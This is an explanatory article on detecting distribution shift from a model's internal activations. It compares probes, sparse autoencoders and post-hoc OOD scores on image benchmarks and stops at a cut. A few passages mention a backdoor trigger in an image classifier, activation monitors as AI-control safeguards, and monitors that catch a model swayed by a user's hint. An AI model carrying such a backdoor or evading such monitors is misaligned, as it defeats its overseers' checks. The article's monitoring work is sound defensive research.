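# Using a model's own internal features to monitor distribution shift in deployment

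## What does it mean to monitor a model through its own features?

A machine-learning model learns from a fixed set of examples and is then used on inputs that nobody has checked in advance. Distribution shift means that those inputs no longer resemble the examples, as when a hospital buys a new scanner, a camera system built for daylight runs at night, or a chatbot gains users in another country. Accuracy often falls, and the output may give no sign of it, since a classifier returns one of its labels for any input. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with aircraft that land by camera, notes that aviation regulators want monitors that catch such inputs while the system runs. Some monitors inspect the raw input or pass it through a second network. Others, called activation monitors, compute a score from the deployed model's own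 internal numbers at runtime and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

### Layers, activations and features

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a ResNet-18, a small network with a standard design for image recognition, to sort photographs into airplanes, cats and trucks. The network receives each photograph as a grid of pixel values. The first layer multiplies and adds these values and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, and each later layer does much the same to the previous layer's output. The vector of numbers that a layer produces for a given input is called an activation. In a ResNet-18, the last activation before the output has 512 numbers. A final layer turns them into three scores, one per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

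Training shapes the layers so that this activation carries information that helps tell the three classes apart, such as the presence of wheels or fur. A feature is a direction or a single unit in activation space that responds to a recognisable property like these. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples for language models. Often, one of the 512 units responds to several properties. Networks can also represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then overlap, so a reading along one direction also picks up traces of the features that overlap with it.

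A linear probe is the simplest way to read out a property named in advance. Training one involves recording a layer's activations for a set of labelled inputs and fitting a linear classifier to them, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes. To read "taken at night" from the three-class network, training finds a weight vector w and a constant b, and the probe scores a new photograph with activation h as w·h + b. A successful probe shows that the property is present in the activation, but not that the network uses it; the labels "cat" and "truck" might not depend on darkness at all. Shi and colleagues stress that establishing use requires altering the feature and measuring the effect on the output.

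A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, much smaller network that learns to rewrite activations, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives its usual form in two lines:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation h into a list f, where σ is a nonlinear function that can set entries to zero. The decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from that list. The list is usually longer than h, but training penalises both non-zero entries and reconstruction errors, so only a few entries are active for any one input. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and together the columns form a learned dictionary. For a photograph of a truck, the autoencoder might rebuild the 512 numbers from a handful of entries that a person would describe as "wheel", "road" and "flat metal". People assign these descriptions afterwards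 by looking at which inputs activate each entry, and the descriptions can be wrong.

### Kinds of shift

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training or reference data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) describes the two main ways image data can shift. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes but the correct label for a given input, P(y|x), stays the same, as when the three-class network receives photographs of cats taken at night or in fog. In semantic shift, the inputs belong to classes the network never learned, as when it receives a photograph of a dog and none of its labels is correct.

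Papers differ on what counts as out-of-distribution, which affects how their results should be read. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for out-of-distribution detectors, counts covariate-shifted images as in-distribution because a good classifier should still label a blurry dog as a dog. It therefore treats flagging the blur as a mistake, even though the same alarm is correct for an operator who wants to know that the lens is dirty.

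OOD inputs also differ in how far they lie from the training data. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues treat pictures of other objects, such as bottles and apples, as near-OOD, and handwritten digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD. For ImageNet, a larger set with a thousand classes, they found no clear way to divide the test sets by meaning, so they labeled the ones that were harder for existing detectors near-OOD and the easier ones far-OOD.

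In a time series, such as daily prices or sensor readings, the order of the data also matters. A regime change is a lasting change in the process that generates the series, for example a jump in its level or volatility. Statisticians call the moment it happens a changepoint. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) lists the mean, trend, variance, distribution and correlation structure among the properties that can change at a changepoint. A single odd reading is not enough to establish a regime change. A forecasting network may have features that respond when the regime changes.

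### Shift in what people ask of language models

A deployed language model doesn't choose from a short list of classes, and much of its distribution shift comes from people asking for different things. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this shift using WildChat, a collection of a million real queries to OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They grouped the English prompts by date, location and type of user (how early the person first appeared and how often they wrote). They then used these groups to build 192 settings in which a model trains on one group of prompts and answers prompts from another.

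In each setting, the paper compared two fine-tuned copies of the same base model. One was trained on the original group of prompts, and the other, called the oracle, on prompts from the new group. A judge model, GPT-4o, picked the better response to each new prompt. When the new prompts came from a later period, the copy trained on earlier data lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%. It lost about 87% when they came from a different type of user and 88% when they came from a different region, with almost no wins. The paper's headline figure of a 73% average loss is the mean of these three loss rates, not a fall in accuracy. The base models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by present standards, so the result applies most directly to specialised models with their own user base.

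Seegmiller and Preum also used the model's own activations to measure how far apart the groups of prompts were. They averaged the final layer's activations over each prompt and compared the resulting sets of points using MAUVE, a similarity score on which low values mean a large shift. Random splits of the data scored 0.96, while time periods averaged 0.54, types of user 0.61 and regions 0.05. The types of user looked more alike than the time periods did, yet the loss rate between them was twice as high. The study's design may explain part of this, because the oracle for a given month also trained on all the earlier months and so had much in common with the model it was compared with. Within the time comparisons, loss did rise with distance. But an operator who ranked all three kinds of shift by distance alone would have put the types of user last, even though their loss rate was close to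 the highest.

### Three questions that a monitor can answer

Distance did not match damage in that case because they measure different things. Whether an input comes from a different distribution, whether the model will get it wrong, and whether the model is processing it in an unusual way are three separate questions. Papers on monitoring often switch between them without saying so.

Whether an input is new depends only on the data, but whether the model will fail on it also depends on the model. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly, and a different network trained on the same data has a different scope. When the researchers brightened the test images step by step for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. At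 the brightest setting, where most predictions were wrong, the network still classified one washed-out cat correctly. It also misclassified an ordinary frog. An ideal detector of unfamiliar inputs would reject the cat and accept the frog.

Real detectors, like ideal ones, can flag harmless novelty. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier's prediction did not change, but the image fell by nearly 40% in the rankings of two well-known detectors, where a lower rank signals a less familiar input.

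Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, using the known origin of every image, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it would catch. Even where all the OOD images came from unknown classes, so that every prediction on them was wrong, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most tests. That figure depends heavily on the mix of inputs. If a classifier is right on 93.7% of familiar images and half of all inputs are novel, a perfect detector misses about 6% of the errors. If one input in a hundred is novel, which is closer to most deployments, it misses about 86%, because most errors then occur on familiar images. People still use novelty as a stand-in for error because the correct answers aren't available at runtime.

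Unusual processing is different from both an unusual input and a wrong answer. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) illustrates it with a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training. The paper's network outputs "airplane" when the image contains an airplane and also, through a different mechanism, whenever it contains a small checkerboard patch. If someone put the patch on a genuine photograph of an airplane, the answer would be right and the picture would look almost ordinary, but the patch might still be what produced the label. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) aims to flag such cases. It starts from a trusted set, examples on which people have checked the model's behaviour, and looks for inputs that the model processes differently. Nobody has to understand the abnormal mechanism to detect it. A wrong answer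 can also come from normal processing. When the three-class network labels a dog "cat", for example, it may be doing just what it does with cats.

### Scores, thresholds and measures

Nearly every monitor reduces an input to a single score and raises an alarm when that score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more shifted inputs but also causes more false alarms. Five terms are enough to describe most of the reported results.

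- AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive, here an OOD input, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It involves no particular threshold.
- FPR95 fixes one. Set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of ID inputs, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts along with them. Lower is better.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall the share of positives that the monitor catches.
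- AUPRC (also AUPR) is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold moves.

Precision and AUPRC depend on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose a monitor has an FPR95 of 20%, so it catches 80% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones. If half of 10,000 inputs are OOD, it raises 4,000 correct alarms and 250 false ones, a precision of 94%. If only 100 of the 10,000 are OOD, it raises 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones, and precision drops to 14% even though AUROC stays the same.

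Some papers reverse the convention for FPR95, so their numbers are not interchangeable with those that use the definition above. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) uses that definition but notes that other studies fix the catch rate for OOD inputs at 95% and report the share of normal inputs wrongly rejected.

### Two ways of reusing features

One way to build an activation monitor is to measure distance from normal. For the three-class network, one would record the activations of many ordinary airplanes, cats and trucks, measure their location and spread, and flag any photograph whose activation falls far outside. The other way is to read a single feature or probe with a known meaning, such as a trained "taken at night" probe, and raise an alarm when its score climbs. Measuring distance doesn't require predicting what will change, but it doesn't show what caused an alarm. A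 probe can identify the change, provided that someone foresaw it and collected examples. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two similar uses for advanced AI systems, routinely scanning internals, much like content moderation, and flagging actions taken for abnormal reasons.

Both approaches need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. A linear probe on an activation of 4,096 numbers takes 4,096 multiplications, while an eight-billion-parameter language model needs roughly eight billion to process one token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives this difference in compute as a central reason for proposals to reuse frozen features rather than pass all the output through a second language model.

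The other attraction is access to internal state, which may hold information that never reaches the output. This is why activation monitors interest people who work on AI control, the design of safeguards meant to hold even if a model has aims its operators do not share. It is less clear how much this access adds. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict whether a language model had changed its answer because of a user's hint. Some monitors used the computations that had produced the answer, while others used the same model's computations on a paraphrase of the conversation, the same words in a different chat format, or the same conversation with an added instruction. Across four models, monitors using the original computations reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, at most 0.014 above the best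 alternative.

The lead was consistent, though, and often larger on cases where a paraphrase would have changed the model's behaviour. The experiment suggests that most of the useful signal remains when the model processes the conversation again from scratch. It does not show that a reader of the text alone would do as well, because all these monitors read activations from the same model.

A monitor that reuses the model's features also misses differences that those features don't capture, whatever threshold it uses. Li and colleagues showed photographs of dogs to their three-class network, trained on cats, airplanes and trucks, and tried to detect them by distance in activation space. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The dogs' activations lay largely among those of the cats, because the network could separate cats from airplanes and trucks without learning what separates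 a cat from a dog.

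## How is an alarm computed from activations, and how well does it work on images?

Distance in activation space, the method that missed the dogs, is one of several ways to turn an activation into an alarm. Most of them are post-hoc, meaning that they compute a score from the last layers of a trained classifier without retraining it. In the formulas below, h is the last activation, and z = Wh + b are the final layer's class scores, or logits. A higher score here always means a more suspicious input, although many papers use the opposite sign.

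### Confidence in the output

The simplest monitor reads only the output. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The largest softmax probability is the network's confidence in its label. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2017), Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed treating low confidence as a warning. Their score, maximum softmax probability (MSP), is s = −max_c p_c, and researchers still compare new detectors with it.

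Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Suppose the three-class network gives one photograph the logits 6, 1 and 0 for airplane, cat and truck, and another the logits 1, −4 and −5. Both get an airplane probability of 0.99, because only the differences between logits matter. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace this blind spot back to a direction in activation space along which h can move without changing the probabilities. The energy score, which Weitang Liu and colleagues introduced in *Energy-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020), keeps the level:

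s = −log Σ_j exp(z_j)

This score is about −6 for the first photograph and −1 for the second, so the second is more suspicious. A later score, GEN (Xixi Liu, Lochman and Zach, 2023), uses the probabilities again, but takes the M largest instead of only the largest. It sums p^γ (1 − p)^γ over them, and a small exponent γ makes the sum sensitive to slight uncertainty in a confident prediction.

None of these scores requires access to the inside of the model. They are therefore the yardstick for how much the activations add.

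### Distance to the nearest class

Kimin Lee and colleagues brought the Mahalanobis distance to this problem in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). Their method first used activations from several layers, but most later work uses only the last one. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, set out the steps. From the training images, compute the mean activation μ_c of each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ that describes how activations scatter around their own class means, pooled over all classes. For a new input, compute

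d_c = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

for every class, and take the smallest value, s = min_c d_c.

The inverse covariance rescales each direction by how much ordinary data vary along it. If an activation has only two numbers, uncorrelated and with variances of 4 and 0.25, a photograph 2 units from the cat mean along the first axis has a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1. A photograph 2 units away along the second axis has a squared distance of 2²/0.25 = 16. Both are the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but the first is one standard deviation away, which is common among cats, and the second is four. If the second photograph is even further from the airplane and truck means, its score is 16.

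All classes share one covariance matrix because each class has too few images to estimate its own. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, while the last activation of a ResNet-50, a larger relative of the ResNet-18, has 2,048 numbers. A matrix estimated from a single class would have no variance in some directions, so it could not be inverted. Sharing one matrix avoids this problem, but it means assuming that every class scatters in the same way, in a bell-shaped cloud.

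Müller and Hein found that this assumption fails badly for some networks. With a SwinV2-B, an image classifier with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO, a hand-checked set of unfamiliar objects. With a less accurate vision transformer (84.5%), the FPR95 was only 31.3%. The difference came from the lengths of the activation vectors. In the SwinV2-B, these varied far more within and between classes than they would in a bell-shaped cloud, and the Mahalanobis score depended largely on length, so inputs with short activation vectors looked normal whatever they showed. Plain black or single-colour images often produce short vectors, so the detector could miss them even though any person would call them strange.

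Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides each activation by its length before computing means, covariance and distances. The activations (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8), so only direction matters. For the SwinV2-B, this roughly halved a measure of how much the classes differ in spread, from 0.26 to 0.12. It changed nothing for the vision transformer, which already fitted the assumption. An older remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance of Ren and colleagues (2021), fits another cloud to all the training data, ignoring class, and subtracts the distance to it. This removes the part of the distance that comes from an image being unusual regardless of class.

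### Neighbours and residuals

A nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about how the activations are distributed. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), Sun, Ming and colleagues stored the length-normalised activations of training images and measured how far a new activation lies from its closest neighbours among them. The score is commonly the distance to the k-th closest. This method needs much more memory than the Mahalanobis score. For ImageNet and a ResNet-50, the full set of stored activations contains 2.6 billion numbers, whereas the Mahalanobis score's class means and covariance matrix contain about 6 million.

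Residual scores start from the observation that training activations do not fill the space evenly. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which they vary most, and what remains of an activation after removing its part along those directions is the residual r. If ordinary images vary almost only along the first of two axes, an activation 0.1 off that axis is unremarkable and one 2 off it is suspicious. *ViM* (2022), by Wang, Li and colleagues, combines this with the output:

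s = α‖r‖ − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The constant α puts the residual on the scale of the logits, so the residual can be treated as the logit of an extra "none of the above" class.

Zöngür and colleagues explain why the directions a classifier ignores might be useful for detecting shift. A ResNet-50 compresses 2,048 numbers into 1,000 logits, so the activation can change along at least 1,048 directions without affecting the output or any score based on it. The researchers sorted directions by their effect on the logits, rather than by variance as ViM does, and found that the ones the classifier ignores separated far-OOD images better than the whole activation did. They suggest that training leaves these directions close to their random starting point, where they still carry general information about the input, because it only rewards telling the classes apart. For near-OOD images, the directions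 that do affect the logits worked better.

### Shaping the activation first

Another family edits the activation, passes the edited version through the final layer, and computes the energy from the new logits. *ReAct* (2021), by Sun, Guo and Li, cuts off large values:

h̃_j = min(h_j, c)

Here c is a high percentile of the activations on training data. With c = 1.5, the activations (0.5, 0.2, 9.0) become (0.5, 0.2, 1.5). The idea came from observing that unfamiliar images often push a few units to abnormally high values, which makes the network overconfident.

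ASH, from *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2023), instead removes most of the activation by setting every value below a chosen percentile of that same activation to zero. One variant, ASH-S, then multiplies the remaining values by exp(Q/Q_p), where Q is the sum of all the values before the cut and Q_p is the sum of the remaining values. For the activation (0.5, 1, 2, 6.5), keeping the top two values gives Q = 10, Q_p = 8.5 and a factor of about 3.2.

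That arithmetic relies on values that are zero or positive. A ResNet meets this condition because it replaces negative values with zero before its last activation. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) reports that only two of the ten high-scoring ImageNet models it checked do so. With negative values, the sum Q can shrink or change sign. For example, the activation (−4, −3, 1, 4) has Q = −2 and Q_p = 5, which gives a factor of 0.67, so the step reduces the surviving values instead of amplifying them.

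The same paper casts doubt on the usual account of why shaping works. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the strongest activations were higher for OOD images than for ordinary ones, as that account predicts, but with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 they were lower. This fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, in which ReAct raised far-OOD AUROC over plain energy by about four points on ImageNet and lowered it slightly on CIFAR-10.

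### Eighteen detectors on one benchmark

OpenOOD v1.5 makes such comparisons possible by testing every detector on the same data. For ImageNet, the normal inputs are 45,000 validation images. The near-OOD group contains NINCO and SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 other categories. The far-OOD group contains iNaturalist (photographs from nature), Textures, and OpenImage-O, a varied collection of everyday pictures. The benchmark reserves a separate slice of OpenImage-O for tuning a detector's constants, such as the cut-off in ReAct.

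In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) ran 18 existing detectors on this benchmark before adding their own signal from sparse features. The table shows the AUROC, in per cent, of ten of the unmodified detectors on three networks: ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides the image into square patches; ResNet-50, a convolutional network; and Swin-T, a smaller transformer that computes attention within local windows.

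| Detector | ViT-B/16 near | ViT-B/16 far | ResNet-50 near | ResNet-50 far | Swin-T near | Swin-T far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 73.5 | 86.0 | 76.0 | 85.2 | 76.8 | 86.3 |
| Energy | 62.4 | 79.0 | 75.9 | 89.5 | 73.2 | 81.3 |
| GEN | 76.3 | 91.4 | 76.9 | 89.8 | 79.0 | 91.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 79.0 | 92.7 | 55.4 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 91.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 80.0 | 92.6 | 76.7 | 86.2 | 78.2 | 92.3 |
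| Mahalanobis++ | 79.9 | 93.3 | 74.7 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 93.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 73.9 | 90.7 | 68.6 | 90.3 | 71.4 | 89.2 |
| ViM | 77.0 | 92.9 | 72.0 | 92.6 | 75.3 | 93.3 |
| ReAct | 69.3 | 85.7 | 77.4 | 93.7 | 75.6 | 88.2 |
| ASH | 53.2 | 51.6 | 78.2 | 95.7 | 46.5 | 44.6 |

The best detector for each network scores between 93 and 96 on far-OOD images, but none of the 18 detectors scores much above 80 on near-OOD images. When the threshold is set so that 95% of normal images pass, the best detector for each network accepts 20% to 25% of far-OOD images and 63% to 66% of near-OOD ones. At that threshold, if one image in a hundred were near-OOD, false alarms would outnumber correct ones by about fourteen to one.

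Part of this gap comes from the benchmark, which grouped the ImageNet test sets by difficulty. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, Zhang and colleagues grouped the test sets by content instead. With a ResNet-18, MSP scored 80.3 on near-OOD and 77.8 on far-OOD, and energy scored 80.9 and 79.8. So digits and textures are not always easier to detect than unfamiliar objects. Still, the ImageNet gap shows that a detector with good average results can be close to useless on entire datasets.

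The choice of network matters as much as the choice of detector. ASH is the best of the 18 detectors with the ResNet-50, on both groups, but no better than guessing with the ViT-B/16. Its average with the ViT-B/16 nearly matches the one Guglielmo and Masana report for ASH-B, a variant that sets all the surviving activations to one value. For ASH-S, they report an average of 22.7 with the same network. A detector that scores that far below 50 does distinguish ordinary photographs from unfamiliar ones, but it ranks the ordinary ones as more suspicious, so an operator who installed it would get alarms on the wrong images.

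The plain Mahalanobis distance shows the opposite pattern, with a near-OOD score of 79.0 on the ViT-B/16 and 55.4 on the ResNet-50. Normalising the activations raises the ResNet-50's score to 74.7 on near-OOD and from 74.1 to 95.1 on far-OOD. But this benefit depends on how the network was trained, so knowing the architecture is not enough to predict which detector will suit it. When Guglielmo and Masana repeated the comparison with the ResNet-50 weights that Müller and Hein had used, normalisation slightly worsened the average FPR95, from 49.5% to 52.0%. With the weights in the table, it improves that average from 71.9% to 39.9%.

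The table also shows roughly how much detectors gain from using activations. Compared with MSP, the best of the 18 detectors gains 2 to 7 points on near-OOD and 7 to 11 on far-OOD. Much of that gain is available from the output alone. GEN, which uses only the output, trails the best detector by 4 points or less on near-OOD and by 2 to 6 on far-OOD, so on these images activations help most when the input is clearly unlike the training data. The comparison favors the best detector, which differs between networks and was picked after seeing the test results.

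### Stronger networks and harder images

The three networks in the table are small by current standards, and larger ones trained on more data do much better on the same sets. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a transformer with 305 million parameters. The best detector accepted 16.9% of the images in NINCO and 33.1% of those in SSB-hard. Shin and Kim's lowest figures for the ViT-B/16 were 46.5% and 82.2%.

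Some of this progress may come from earlier training on the test categories. SSB-hard takes its categories from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection on which EVA02-L was trained before its final tuning on the thousand ImageNet classes. Although the last layer was tuned without the SSB-hard categories, the rest of the network had probably already been trained on them. This helps an operator whose anomalies resemble something in ImageNet-21k, but it makes the score a poor guide to performance on objects absent from the network's training data.

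Rozumnyi and colleagues then built a harder test from labelling mistakes in ImageNet. Earlier annotators had rechecked the 50,000 validation images and assigned none of the thousand labels to 2,597 of them. Two or three people reviewed each of these using image search and AI descriptions, and kept the 655 that clearly showed something outside the thousand classes. One showed a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. Because these images were collected the same way as the normal ones, a detector cannot rely on differences in source or style.

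Across eight classifiers and 21 detectors, the lowest FPR95 was 64.4%, from relative Mahalanobis distance on normalised activations of DINOv3-7B (6.7 billion parameters). The best result for a ResNet-50 was 80.2%. A Mahalanobis-family detector did best on six of the eight classifiers, usually by a small margin. With 655 images, sampling error is below four percentage points either way, far too small to explain the difference from NINCO.

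A further experiment suggests that the information was present but the score failed to extract it. The experiment used vision-language models, which place images and text in a common space, to compare each image with the names of the thousand classes and with a list of other names. When a language model wrote the list by guessing close relatives of each class, the best vision-language model still accepted 51% of the OOD images. When the list contained the true names of the unfamiliar objects, it accepted 6%. A list of true names is not available in deployment, because writing it requires knowing the anomalies in advance.

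### Detectors from 2026

Recent detectors mostly refine the families above, and several build on Mahalanobis distance. Kim and Yoon (2026) observed in *MahaVar* that an ordinary image tends to lie close to one class mean and far from the rest, while an unfamiliar one lies at a moderate distance from many. Suppose a cat's squared distances to the three class means are 1, 16 and 16, and an unfamiliar object's are 9, 10 and 11. The variance of the first set is 50 and of the second 0.67. MahaVar subtracts a multiple of this variance from the smallest distance, so an image that is much closer to one class than to the others gets a lower alarm score.

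The multiple is a constant that someone has to choose, and its proper size depends on the scale of the activations. VarRatio, from Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, avoids the choice by taking a ratio:

s = log(min_c d_c) − log(Var_c d_c)

This gives −3.9 for the cat and 2.6 for the strange object. Rescaling all the activations shifts every score by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. VarRatio beat Mahalanobis++ on 16 of 17 networks without using any OOD images. The researchers offer it mainly as a measurement tool for the experiment described below.

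*DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, changes the detector's input. In many image networks, each channel of the last layers produces a map of values over the picture, and the network averages the map into a single number. This loses detail, since a map with 49 positions averages to 1 whether every value is 1 or one value is 49 and the rest are zero. *DAVIS* recovers some of that detail by using the maximum of each map or by adding a multiple of its standard deviation to the mean. With a Swin-B network and a nearest-neighbour score, the standard-deviation version cut the average FPR95 on five far-OOD sets from 69.1% to 37.2%, compared with 49.6% for the best competing method. The improvement was smaller on near-OOD images with a ResNet-50, where *DAVIS* lowered the best earlier method's error rate by only 2.6% in relative terms.

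Guglielmo and Masana tried to make shaping work safely on networks with negative activations. Their method, RAS, keeps the order of an activation's values but replaces the values with a fixed profile, the average sorted activation of normal images. If the profile is 6, 2, 1, then the activation (0.3, 9, 4) becomes (1, 6, 2). On the ViT-B/16, RAS raised the average AUROC of the energy score from 72.4 to 81.5, whereas ASH-S had lowered it to 22.7. Mahalanobis++, a distance-based method, still does better on the same network, averaging 87.9 in Shin and Kim's results. RAS needs no tuning, but on the ResNet-50 it scores about four points lower than the best tuned shaping method.

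### Choosing a monitor

These results are enough to shortlist detectors for an image classifier. Mahalanobis++ is the only one of the 18 detectors to exceed 93 on far-OOD with all three networks, and its near-OOD results never fall below 74.7. GEN is a sensible choice when only the network's output is available. ASH is worth using only on networks whose last activation has no negative values, and only after a test.

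A ranking of detectors on everyday photographs may not carry over to other kinds of image. *SABRE* (2026) compared detectors on features from CLIP, a vision-language model, first on natural images and then on microscope images of tissue. Detectors based on confidence fell from the top of the ranking to below chance, scoring normal tissue as more anomalous than real outliers, while Mahalanobis distance held up. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports that the best detector also changes when the vision-language model is replaced and the data stay the same. The table is therefore weak evidence of how detectors would rank on images from a hospital scanner or a factory camera, and an operator would learn more from a trial on a few hundred images from the actual site.

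Every OOD image in the table belongs to a new class, so the figures don't directly measure how well the detectors handle fog, blur or a worn sensor. Zhang and colleagues ran a second version of the benchmark that also counts corrupted and restyled images of known classes as normal. All the detectors they tried struggled to accept these images while rejecting new classes.

Operators can train a monitor on anomalies they have collected, but it may be less accurate on anomalies from a new source. Lee and Kang fitted detectors to a mix of normal and OOD images, then tested them on unused images from the same OOD dataset, which is the usual check, and on an OOD dataset not used in the fitting. For a linear classifier on the activations, the average AUROC fell from 98.9 on the first test to 91.7 on the second for ImageNet, and from 94.5 to 74.7 for CIFAR-100. VarRatio, which requires no fitting,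 scored 89.1 on ImageNet and 80.8 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, the trained monitor therefore scored almost 14 points higher than VarRatio on the usual check but 6 points lower on anomalies from a new source.

The classifier had learned to recognise a particular dataset. For linear scores, Lee and Kang derive the size of the illusion from geometry. Let Δ be the displacement from the average normal activation to the average activation of the dataset used for testing, and θ the angle between Δ and the average displacement of the other OOD datasets. The loss in separation from never having seen the test dataset is then

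‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ)

where lengths and angles are measured after the same rescaling as in the Mahalanobis distance. If all anomalies lay in the same direction from normal, θ would be zero and nothing would be lost. For scores that can tell which class an image resembles, the average cosine was only 0.42, because different OOD datasets lie near different classes. For scores that see the distances to the classes only in sorted order, without knowing which distance belongs to which class, it was 0.91. Sorting thus protects a fitted monitor against most of the illusion, and it costs nothing to do.

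When Lee and Kang chose the multiple in MahaVar's formula on the benchmark's validation set, as is normal practice, the two tests agreed to within 0.02 points on both ImageNet and CIFAR-100. A small collection of past anomalies is therefore safe for tuning a single constant like this one, but a monitor with more constants to tune needs testing on anomalies from a source not used for tuning.

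## Do sparse features detect shift better than raw activations?

The detectors in that comparison use raw activations, in which overlapping features are mixed together. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) separates an activation into a short list of active features, which might make a shift easier to detect. For example, an unfamiliar image could activate an unusual combination of features even though its activation is a typical distance from the class means. Researchers published three image detectors based on this idea in 2026, and others use SAE features to monitor language models and forecasting networks. The three image detectors beat many older ones, but their experiments provide little evidence that sparsity is the reason.

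### One autoencoder per layer

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call their detector SAID. They take a finished classifier and train a separate autoencoder on the activations of each of four layers, using only ImageNet's training images. These are top-k autoencoders, which keep the k largest entries of each code and set the rest to zero. For every layer l and class c, the researchers average the codes of the training images into a mean code μ_{c,l}. At runtime, the classifier assigns a new image to some class ĉ, and SAID compares the image's code f_l at each layer with the mean code of that class:

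s = −(1/|L|) Σ_l cos(f_l, μ_{ĉ,l})

L is the set of layers, and the minus sign makes higher scores more suspicious. Suppose a truck's mean code has the values 4, 3 and 0 for "wheel", "road" and "fur". An image with the code (8, 6, 0) has a cosine of 1 with this mean, even though its features are twice as active. Another image that the classifier calls a truck, with the code (0, 3, 4), has a cosine of only 0.36. The score thus depends on the relative strengths of the active features, not on their overall strength.

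On eight sets of unfamiliar images, SAID averaged an AUROC of 92.4 with a ViT-B/16, compared with 89.4 for the Mahalanobis distance, the best of seven older detectors. With a ResNet-50, SAID averaged 89.6 and ViM 89.3, but SAID's FPR95 was slightly worse (30.5% against 29.3%). Most of the lead on the ViT comes from textures, handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and chest X-rays, which look nothing like ImageNet images. On the two near-OOD sets, SAID and the relative Mahalanobis distance were within 0.1 points of each other.

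The seven rivals did not include Mahalanobis++, the strongest all-round detector in the earlier comparison. Shin and Kim ran it on five of the same eight sets. The two papers' results for the energy score agree to the first decimal, so the networks are almost certainly the same, and the AUROCs can stand side by side:

| Network and detector | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
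|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, SAID | 72.6 | 87.3 | 96.4 | 95.3 | 92.9 |
| ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis++ | 72.6 | 87.2 | 96.2 | 90.9 | 92.7 |
| ResNet-50, SAID | 64.3 | 78.4 | 92.0 | 97.6 | 87.5 |
| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis++ | 66.4 | 83.0 | 94.9 | 98.3 | 92.1 |

On the ViT, the two detectors perform similarly except on Textures. On the ResNet-50, Mahalanobis++ performs better on all five sets, and it needs only the last activation and no autoencoder.

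### What the earlier layers contribute

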